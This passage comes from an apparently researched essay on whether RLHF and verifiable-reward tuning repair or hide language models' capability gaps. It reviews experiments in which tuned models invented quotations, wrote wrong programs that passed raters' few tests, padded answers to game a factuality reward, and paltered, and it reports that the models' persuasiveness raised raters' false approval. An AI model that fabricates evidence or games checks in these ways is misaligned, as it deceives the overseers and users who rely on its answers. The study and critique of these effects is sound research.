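| Both, plus 100 mixed chains | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 mixed chains | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

Reinforcement learning did not help where the model never succeeded, but it raised both measures a lot where the model succeeded occasionally, so "only elicits" understates its effect. One of the other models, Gemma-3-1B, had never practised mixed chains and solved no test problems before training, yet its pass@1 rose to 48%. Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to work.

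*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result. With reinforcement learning, models that had seen two-part problems became able to solve problems with three to five parts, but models that knew only the separate skills did not improve. In *OMEGA* (2025), too, training greatly improved the mathematical skills it covered, but accuracy on problems that required a new strategy mostly stayed near zero.

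Evidence from models' internals is less settled. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a billion-parameter model through training and found that its internal signals of a reasoning mistake became no clearer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that were absent early in training but active by the end, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviour. Each finding may be correct for the models studied.

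Behavioural evidence suggests that RLVR can make rare successes reliable and sometimes extend them to harder problems, but it has trouble when the model never succeeds to begin with. A true capability gap will therefore usually survive this training unless someone also supplies the missing knowledge or method. Average scores can conceal such a gap. In one of Yue and colleagues' tests, average accuracy rose even as the number of problems the model never solved increased.

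Elicitation still has great practical value, especially in fields without automatic checks. A mathematician with a proof checker can run a model 256 times and keep the one proof that works. A patient usually has only one answer to go on, so raising the chance that it is right from 10% to 90% matters more than whether the knowledge was already in the model.

### A factuality reward that pays for filler

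Verifiable rewards also depend on checking the right thing. Several research groups have tried to make models more factual by rewarding claims that outside evidence supports. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five such methods and could not fully reproduce the published results of any. They then applied all five to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. None made it substantially more factual than the untuned model, and two lowered its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions by about 18 and 25 points.

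One of the methods, FactGRPO, illustrates what can go wrong. The main part of its reward is

S / (1 + T)

where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that the evidence supports. An answer with ten claims, eight of them supported, scores 8/11, or 0.73. If the model adds ten true statements that have nothing to do with the question, the score rises to 18/21, or 0.86. The full reward includes a term for relevance, but it was too weak to prevent this, and answers with more filler still scored higher.

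About 36% of the biographies that the FactGRPO model wrote contained filler, but the other methods that gave long answers had rates at least as high. The untuned model also produced irrelevant claims, and discounting such claims lowered its precision by about 7 points, compared with about 4 for the FactGRPO model. The reward clearly has a loophole, but the experiment gives little evidence that training taught the model to exploit it. The FactGRPO model was also trained for only a tenth of the published number of steps, and longer training might have produced either more filler or more of the promised benefit.

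Defenders of expert feedback can reply that the problem is this particular reward, which developers can fix. Amatya and colleagues themselves suggest exploring rewards that credit only relevant, supported claims. Under such a reward, the padded answer in the example above would score 8/21, or 0.38, and adding filler would lower the score.

The reply is reasonable, but the repair needs a reliable way to judge relevance. Amatya and colleagues used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims and checked its decisions against those of two human annotators. The filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. A reward based on that filter would give no credit for many useful statements, and a model trained on it might learn to leave them out.

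## The case that comparisons carry too little information

Both arguments so far depend on whether labellers notice errors. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue that tuning can leave a model far from the best it could have been even if labellers never make a mistake and a developer can collect unlimited comparisons. Their reason is that a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much. A pharmacist may prefer one answer because it avoids a fatal dose and another because its list is tidier, but each preference is recorded as a single win.

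### Tuning as an election

Zhao and colleagues treat a pretrained model as a fixed set of strategies for answering, such as replying directly or working slowly and checking each step. In their account, tuning adds no strategies and only changes which queries go to which strategy. The language model turns each query into an internal representation, then picks a strategy based on it. There are far more possible queries than representations, so many queries have to share a strategy.

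Choosing a strategy for a group of queries is then like an election, with the queries as voters and the strategies as candidates. The numbers below show the problem for three queries that share a representation.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total score | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

The last column uses the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. A wins with 4 points, although C has the highest total score. C, a compromise candidate, is nearly as good as A on two queries and much better on the third, but it never comes first.

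RLHF behaves like this election because of how it fits the reward model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when comparisons depend on information that is not in the reward model's input, the Bradley–Terry method ranks the options by Borda count. In the example, A beats C, C beats B and A beats B, each on two queries out of three. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B, so training would push the model towards A.

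A different voting rule would not help. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every rival head to head, but here A is that option, so a majority vote would choose it too. The comparisons lack the information needed to choose correctly. If C had scored 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, every comparison would have come out the same way, but C's total would have been 0.25 and A would have been the right choice. An algorithm given only comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases, so whatever it chooses will be wrong in at least one of them.

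The argument holds only if the model must use the same strategy for every query. A model that could separate query 3 from the others would use B there and A elsewhere, for a total of 3, and comparisons would be enough to teach it to do so. This matters for specialised fields. A large model can probably treat pharmacology questions differently from requests for a poem, because pharmacology has a distinctive vocabulary. It may be much harder to separate a routine question about a drug from one that only looks routine.

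This view predicts failures that persist but are not hidden. A model tuned to use strategy A still scores 0 on query 3, and an infallible labeller rejects its answer every time. The false positive rate is therefore zero, and a developer who reads the rejected answers will find the problem. Strategy C also remains in the model, so a well-chosen prompt might bring it out. If so, the model has an elicitation failure, not a capability gap in the strict sense. Such failures are hidden only if labellers overlook errors, which may also happen.

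### How large the loss can be

The usual measure of the loss is distortion, the best achievable average score divided by the score the trained model gets. In the example, choosing A instead of C gives a distortion of 2.3/2, or 1.15. Zhao and colleagues prove that it can be far worse. For any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there is some objective for which the distortion is at least on the order of

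√(number of strategies)

provided that queries greatly outnumber both strategies and representations.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a model has 100 strategies, and its queries fall into ten equal groups that all share one representation. Each group has a different best strategy. Any algorithm must use at least one of those ten strategies no more than a tenth of the time. Let that rarely used strategy score 1 on its own group, where all the others score about 0, and let every strategy score about 0.01 on the other nine groups, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings. The trained model averages at most about 0.019. A model that always used the rarely used strategy would average 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about 51.

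These scores are tailored to the algorithm's choice, and another algorithm would have a different bad case. So the theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not estimate how much real training loses. Nobody can calculate the bound for a real model, because nobody knows how many strategies such a model has. The theorem does imply that collecting more comparisons, or processing them better, cannot remove the risk. The bad case also resembles a specialised field, in that the right method matters enormously for a small share of queries, while almost any method will do for many others.

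Real labellers are inconsistent, and this may actually help. If they choose one answer 95% of the time and another only 55% of the time, the difference suggests which preference is stronger. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies a related problem, in which the disagreement is between users with different tastes, and finds that such noise makes the worst case much less severe. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the best factor that any method can guarantee in that setting:

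(β/2) · (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

Here β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. It is unrelated to the β in the training objective. The table applies the formula to answers valued between 0 and 1.

| β | How often a person prefers an answer worth 1 to an answer worth 0 | Guaranteed limit on distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
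| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

Comparisons carry less information about the size of a difference as people become more reliable, because someone who always picks the better answer does so whether the gap is small or large. By this reasoning, replacing crowd workers with experts would make each comparison more accurate but less informative about how much better the chosen answer is.

Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on noise in labels to show how much better one answer is than another. Labellers may waver because a question is confusing, not because the answers are close in value, and a developer would need to know in advance how wavering relates to value. They also prove that one plausible kind of noise doesn't help. If the chance of choosing an answer is its share of the two scores combined, then 0.9 against 0.1 and 0.009 against 0.001 both produce a 90% preference, although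 the first choice matters a hundred times more. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, found some evidence that the standard Bradley–Terry assumption is wrong. They asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and the amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than the model implies.

Measured losses have been much smaller than the worst case. When Brodkey and colleagues simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees, a standard method had an average distortion of 1.28 in the worst-served group, and their own method reduced this to 1.08, but a language model has far more possible strategies than four. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee for users whose preferences differ, if the compared answers come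 from the model that the developer is about to tune. Its severe failures arise when the answers come from a very different source.

Preference tuning can also directly improve a model's mathematics. A set of course slides, RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, describes an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 76.0% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Its score rose to 81.5% after the developers tuned it on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model's answer counted as better than a 1-billion-parameter model's. Training it instead to imitate the 3-billion-parameter model's answers lowered the score to 70.3%. Even comparisons between two mediocre answers therefore carried useful information. This is evidence against any claim that comparisons usually carry too little information to teach a skill, though the theorem does not claim that.

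### Whether comparisons suppress careful reasoning

Zhao and colleagues go beyond the theorem when they explain why RLHF did less for reasoning than for politeness or following instructions. Reasoning models often backtrack: they stop, recheck a step and redo it. This slows them down on easy problems but lets them solve some hard ones they would otherwise get wrong, so it is a compromise candidate like strategy C.

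Suppose a direct strategy solves 70 problems out of 100, and a careful one solves the same 70 plus 20 more, but with longer answers. A labeller who always recognises correct answers, and prefers the shorter one when both are correct, will choose the direct strategy 70 times and the careful one 20 times. Training on those choices favours the direct strategy, even though it solves 20 fewer problems.

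To see whether labellers would choose this way, Zhao and colleagues took up to 50 problems each from MATH and LiveBench, a test that includes logic puzzles. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no special training in reasoning, wrote ten answers to each problem. The researchers paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that didn't, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a labeller to choose between them. They gave it either detailed instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT or a brief request to pick the better solution.

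| Share of pairs in which the judge preferred the direct answer | MATH | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 78% | 52% |
| Brief instructions | 94% | 70% |
| Detailed instructions, shortest answer of each kind | 72% | 56% |
| Brief instructions, shortest answer of each kind | 78% | 70% |

The preference for direct answers remained when the researchers compared the shortest answers of each kind, so it isn't only a dislike of length. But the judge was a model, and an expert might value a visible check more highly. The test also left out every case in which backtracking determined whether the answer was right. It supports the first half of the argument, that direct answers win when both are right, but doesn't show how often those wins outnumber the cases where care improves the answer.

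The second half of the argument requires that a model cannot learn when to backtrack. Zhao and colleagues examined answers to ten problems by DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. They found that the vast majority of its backtracking corrected no error, and concluded that models learn to backtrack as a general habit. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) found more selective backtracking. Reinforcement learning left the overall amount about the same, but backtracking rose on correct attempts and fell from 31.4 to 27.7 on incorrect ones. Some of the rise may have come from the trained model solving harder problems, which need more corrections, but the fall on incorrect attempts doesn't fit a general habit.

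Developers can also avoid scoring a model's reasoning on labellers' preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied its helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to minimise interference with the reasoning before it. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested this approach in isolation. They trained small Llama and Qwen models to reason at length before answering, using an ordinary preference-based reward model that scored only the answer. These models beat otherwise identical ones trained without the reasoning by 1.5 to 4 points on average.

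That is good evidence that preference rewards need not suppress reasoning. It is weaker evidence about specialised competence, because the largest gains were in chat. On a test of general academic knowledge, one Qwen model scored 67.3 with reasoning and 72.8 without. The suppression Zhao and colleagues describe thus seems to be a real danger when labellers compare whole worked solutions, but it seems avoidable if they are shown only the result.

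### Recording how much better an answer is

As one remedy, Zhao and colleagues propose that labellers declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. In the example with 100 problems, the 70 pairs of correct answers would become ties and the careful strategy would win 20 to 0. This works when success is close to all-or-nothing, as in a calculation, but not when answers succeed by degrees. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, training on the 20% of pairs with the widest gaps in quality often did as well as training on all of them, which gives some support for concentrating on clear differences. However, the researchers measured each gap with a reward model that they treated as perfect.

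Where developers know that careful methods work, they could also instruct labellers to favour them. The most general remedy is to collect some scores alongside the comparisons, perhaps by having labellers flag especially bad answers. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that distortion can be kept below a fixed limit if the number of scores grows in proportion to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies. Going from a thousand strategies to a million would therefore require only four times as many scores.

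Developers have avoided scores because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states, a person cannot give a paragraph a meaningful number but can reliably say which of two is better. The payment question used by Whitfill and Slocum avoids this problem because people still compare two answers and then put a price on the difference. Their 25,000 judgements took labellers roughly 6–10% longer than plain choices. In one test, labellers also said which of two models they preferred overall, when the two differed on only three prompts. Training on the prices favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on plain choices did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, so plain choices were usually enough.

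In full training runs, the model trained on prices picked the preferred answer about as often as the other model (51.6% against 51.1%). It did better where the answers differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse where they differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). That shift would be desirable in medicine, but the prompts were everyday conversations and nobody actually paid. A price is useful in a specialised field only if the labeller knows how serious an error would be, and a chemist may find that harder to judge than which of two syntheses is better. Many developers could start with the strength-of-preference ratings they already collect and discard.

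## Whether approval rises when correctness does not

If preference tuning hides weaknesses, people should approve a larger share of a model's answers after tuning, even on tasks where its accuracy has not improved. If expert feedback repairs weaknesses, approval and correctness should rise together. To find out which happens, researchers need tasks with a reliable answer key, judges who can't see the key, and versions of the same model from before and after tuning.

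Few studies have all of these. The most prominent is an experiment Wen and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. Other researchers often cite it as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but a later examination of its code casts doubt on that reading.

### Reading questions and programs

Wen and colleagues used a reading task and a programming task. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages (about 5,000 tokens on average). Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question. The researchers kept only the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a set of algorithmic puzzles with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct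 only if it passed every test.

Both models were small and are now old. For reading, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 human answers with arguments. For programming, they trained Deepseek-Coder-7B on about 2,100 correct programs. Reinforcement learning then used one of three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers and the arguments for them.
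- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the programming reward imitated this. The reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two raters' verdicts. True correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

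The researchers then hired 35people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the reading answers. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question, although reading a passage of that length takes roughly 15 minutes. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests. None of the raters knew which version of the model had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had also dropped trainees who did badly, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued, so the remaining raters were probably harder to fool than average.

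### What the raters approved

The raters judged answers to 250 questions per task. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
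| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

On questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning, the false positive rate rose by 24.1 points for reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points for programming. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than random guessing.

The figures also give a rough idea of where the extra approval went. When raters newly approve a wrong answer, both approval and the error rate go up. When they newly approve a right answer, approval goes up and the error rate goes down. If correctness stayed exactly the same, the rise in approved wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the two changes:

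(change in approval + change in error rate) / 2

For programming this is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14.4 points, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. For reading with the general reward, wrong answers account for 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the task-specific reward, raters approved 10.8 points more wrong answers and 4.8 points fewer right ones. That model's arguments seem to have made raters worse at judging both wrong and right answers, which greater trust alone would not explain.

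The error rate rose for most raters (71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming), so a few gullible or lazy ones could not have produced these results. The programmers also spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models directly on true correctness and had people judge a sample of 160 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. On the reading task, the arguments stayed unconvincing because the model was not rewarded for improving them, and raters often said they were unsure. So the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the models misleading.

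### How the tuned models persuaded people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the tuned version's was more convincing. Asked what would follow from redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, the tuned model wrongly answered that publishers' funds would increase. It supported this with invented quotations about studies that put the benefits at $1.7 billion a year for Britain and $16 billion for the United States. A rater agreed with the answer because of these statistics. But the figures concerned national economies, so they would not have supported the answer even if the quotations had been real.

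The tuned model's arguments were also more consistent. In one case, the untuned model's answer started by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. The tuned model's answers usually supported one option throughout, used passages that seemed to back it, and contained subtler errors about cause and effect.

In programming, the untuned model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the tuned model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. One program from the tuned model passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untuned model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, yet it often failed the rater's first test. The tuned model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found them hard to read and relied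 on their few tests instead.

The tuned model made fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. This is a small but real improvement, because such mistakes make programs crash. But they had also helped raters recognise unsound programs. With fewer of these mistakes, the deeper errors that remained were harder to notice, and a probe of the model's internal signals did little better than chance at finding them.

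### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. When they ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They also found that each tuned model gave a single letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The published starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

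Chandna and colleagues found that this happened because the model could not read most of the story. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough to answer the question. In 86 to 88% of cases it did not.

The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they could learn which arguments sound convincing but could not check them against the text. The task-specific reward model was trained on human verdicts from an earlier study. The judges in that study could not read the whole story either, but they had help that the reward model lacked, such as debates between models and a tool that confirmed whether a quotation was genuine.

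In their own run, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. Llama 2 could not process texts that long, so they used Llama-3.1-8B instead. They also had the language model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to explain how to recognise quotations that did not match the story. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

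This is strong evidence that the original reading result depended on an unusual set-up. A general reward model trained on ordinary people's preferences can apparently improve another model's answers, at least when both models have the text. That supports the view that preference tuning repairs weaknesses, although the new model may already have had most of the reading ability it needed.

The new run covers only one of the three settings, because each run took eight GPUs about three days and the researchers had a small budget. It also had no human raters, so it did not measure approval or the false positive rate. A model that is right 72% of the time may still argue very persuasively when it is wrong.

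The run also changed several things at once. To separate their effects, Chandna and colleagues took the stories away again but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy fell back to little better than chance, so access to the stories explains most of the improvement. However, the reward hacking, which they define as rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the missing text alone caused it. The older model or the old instructions must have contributed too.

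Their definition is also stricter than necessary for studying hidden gaps, because tuning can hide a gap without lowering accuracy. A run that ended near chance accuracy might still have produced more convincing wrong answers, and only human raters could have shown whether it did.

The programming result is more reliable. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have led the model to write dense, unreadable programs. They did not retrain the programming model, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The reward explains why the tuned programs were so good at passing the raters' tests, which the limits do not. The model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, and the raters' tests were also few and easy.

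### Whether the flaws were part of the design

Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the supervision weak on purpose. They wanted to see whether a model trained on flawed judgements would mislead people, and they had neither told it to deceive nor directly rewarded deception. In their view, a reward model that is not shown the story imitates a real labeller, who has no time to check a long source for every answer. They added that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that companies with fewer resources than the leading developers may face the same limits.

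Labellers who compare chatbot answers often spend about a minute on each, and an answer about a long contract or a set of trial results may depend on documents they never open. A reward model trained on their choices would then learn what seems right to someone who hasn't read the source. The human raters in the experiment were in a similar position, since they had the passage but could not read all of it.

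The reply is less convincing about the language model, because a labeller's lack of time is no reason to withhold the full story from the model that has to answer the question. Training on true correctness did raise accuracy even with the shortened stories, so the model had some room to improve, but probably much less than with the full text.

The original paper also presented the set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline, and readers took it that way. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned that the reward model didn't see the passage. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the language model's inputs, so readers could easily have taken the list for shorthand. In their reply, Wen and colleagues described the study as a model organism, meaning a model deliberately built with a known flaw to study the consequences.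 On that description, the experiment shows what RLHF can do when the reward model lacks essential information, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary RLHF has the same effect.

### What the judge needs to know

An invented example shows why the judge's information matters. Suppose a judge approves 70% of plainly written right answers, and approves a polished wrong answer whenever the error goes unnoticed. If the judge notices 20% of errors, the judge approves 80% of polished wrong answers, and training favours them over plain right ones. If the judge notices 60% of errors, that approval rate falls to 40%, and training favours right answers, provided that the model can produce them.

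The share of errors that a judge notices can also fall during training. In the reading task, raters rejected 53 to 59% of wrong answers before tuning and only 30 to 35% afterwards. A judge who can initially train a model to give correct answers may therefore no longer be able to do so as the model's answers become more persuasive.

*When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical paper from 2024, analyses judges who see only part of what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that training on their preferences can lead to two kinds of failure. The reasoning starts from an identity:

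judge's average score = true quality + average overestimate − average underestimate

If a judge scores one system above another that is truly better, the judge either overestimates the worse system more or underestimates it less. The paper calls the first case deceptive inflation, as when a program suppresses its error messages. It calls the second overjustification, in which the system sacrifices real quality to make its good work more visible. The theorem does not establish how large either effect will be, and neither can occur when the judge sees everything relevant.

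In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of information more directly, with 200 human participants. In an online shopping task, a chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer could see only some of the features and had to ask about others, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. The researchers tuned two copies of Llama-3-8B on the preferences of a larger model that played the customer. This simulated customer judged one copy on the conversation alone, but judged the other after learning whether the product it had bought met its requirement.

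People then shopped with one chatbot or the other. They rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again.

| | Training judge saw only the conversation | Training judge also learned the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
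| True value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The true value was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. On this scale, the chatbot whose judge had seen only the conversation left people slightly worse off on average than buying nothing. Their ratings right after the conversation did not reflect this, and Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for that chatbot between those ratings and the true value of the choices.

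This is cleaner evidence for the role of information than the rerun of the reading experiment, because the two chatbots differed only in the information their training judge had. But the human study did not include the untuned chatbot, so it cannot show that tuning raised people's approval. In the simulated training runs, ratings did rise while true value fell. Anyone who could see the product details could also check the relevant facts very easily, whereas most scientific errors are harder to check.

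*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in chatbots' language. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, a 48% increase. In the paper's shopping test, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). These measures track misleading language rather than the share of correct answers, so they do not show that correctness stayed the same.

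*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026) trained Qwen3 models with a reward based only on changing a listener's beliefs, regardless of whether the models' claims were true. The listener had either a neutral or a stubborn profile. In one test with the stubborn listener, 100 steps of training increased the number of invented claims from about one per game to more than six. No developer would choose this reward for a medical model, but a reward model that cannot check any claim might come close to it in practice.

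Preference tuning on poor information sometimes fails instead of making answers more persuasive. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, trained large models on demonstrations and comparisons from smaller, less reliable ones. On school mathematics and database queries, direct preference optimisation brought little or no improvement, and sometimes made the models worse. The same method did improve the mathematics when the judge always recognised the right answer.

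Ye and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With an unreliable judge, a weak penalty led to overoptimisation, while a strong one kept the model from changing enough to correct its errors. They measured correctness but not approval in these tasks, so any gaps that persisted may not have been hidden. They got better results by using the same unreliable comparisons to replace bad demonstrations, then training a fresh model on the corrected set.

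They also had people compare answers to everyday instructions in 30 to 60 seconds each. These hurried judgements worked about as well as reliable ones had in the simulations, probably because the differences were easy to see. Whether a short time limit makes a judge unreliable therefore depends on how long an error takes to find.

### Judges of specialised work

None of the raters in these experiments judged research-level work. A person needs only the passage and enough time to assess a QuALITY answer, and the student programmers could run any program they doubted. Someone judging a specialised answer may lack the source documents, the time to redo a calculation, the relevant knowledge or the equipment to test a prediction. An expert has the knowledge but may still lack the rest. For example, a cardiologist who knows every relevant guideline may still need to read a patient's records to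 tell whether a summary of them is accurate.

The condition about information should therefore apply to specialised fields, since the reasoning behind it is not specific to reading or shopping. The size of the effect may differ, because the 18 and 24 point rises came from models with about seven billion parameters, trained with rewards that left out most of what mattered. Expert labellers with two hours and full access to the sources might reverse the result, as full stories did for the reading model.

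No later study seems to have repeated the human part of the experiment with the full stories, or to have compared a model before and after tuning with specialists as raters. The closest evidence comes from *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), in which students judged answers by GPT, Claude and Gemini models to problems about digital logic circuits. On seven questions for which no model matched the official solution, the students marked wrong answers as correct in 68% of their judgements. That is about as high as the false positive rates for the tuned reading models. But the study did not test untuned versions of the models, so the difficulty of the problems alone may explain the figure.

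An older experiment shows that well-hidden errors are possible in technical work. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trained a model to write convincing solutions with subtle mistakes. As training went on, the mistakes became confined to smaller parts of the solution, and contractors with limited time found them harder to spot. Since the researchers rewarded the deception, the experiment doesn't show how often it arises by accident.

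The programming result from Wen and colleagues is probably the best guide to specialised fields, because partial checks are common there. A chemist may confirm that the atoms in a proposed reaction balance without finding out whether the reaction would happen, and a statistician may check a formula without checking the data. A model that learns to satisfy only those checks will make errors that experts don't have time to find.

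## Whether expert labellers can see the errors

Expert labellers can help correct a model's mistakes only if they notice them. A chemist may miss an error because the answer takes two hours to check and the job allows ten minutes, because the question belongs to another branch of chemistry, or because chemists never make that kind of error themselves. Experts may also disagree about whether an answer is wrong. More money can buy more checking time and often a better-matched specialist, and it can pay for extra labellers to cancel out careless mistakes. It helps much less with errors that every available expert tends to overlook.

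### Too little time

In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to referee AI-written proofs from the second batch of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems with no published solutions. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that two or three referees judged the answers to each problem. With ten problems and four AI systems, that would be about 12 hours of expert time per answer if the referees worked eight-hour days. Some correct proofs were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them.

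Checking one answer for 12 hours costs $1,200 at the $100 an hour that one company paid biology PhDs. Checking both answers in each of 10,000 comparisons would cost about $24 million, roughly what Mercor pays its contractors in six days. A large developer could afford that, but not the same checking for the million or so pairs that some training recipes use. Time is therefore the easiest of these problems to fix with money. A shortage of suitable people is harder to fix, because only a few mathematicians may be able to referee a given research proof.

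### Questions outside an expert's speciality

Expertise is often much narrower than the name of a field suggests. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions with short answers, shows how much this can matter. Nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed to it, and reviewers with graduate degrees assessed the questions. But its makers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full, because many questions were too specialised (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). Experts spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

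In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using its own literature-searching AI agent and independent experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed, that it is probably a solid, and that published accounts of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

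The exam's makers responded with their own review, which found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers in biology, chemistry and health. They put the rate for the whole exam at 15.4%. They argued that a fair check needs several reviewers and a reply from the question's author. The 18% rose to 25%, fairly close to FutureHouse's figure, when a single dissenting reviewer counted against a question. In several cases only one reviewer knew the crucial fact, such as a result in a decades-old paper. Some other answers came from contributors' own experiments, so outsiders could not easily look them up.

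That defence of the exam also points to a problem with preference labels. If only one of five labellers knows the old paper, a majority vote will overrule the one who is right. Spending more on general chemists doesn't fix this, so the money should go towards finding a chemist who knows the paper.

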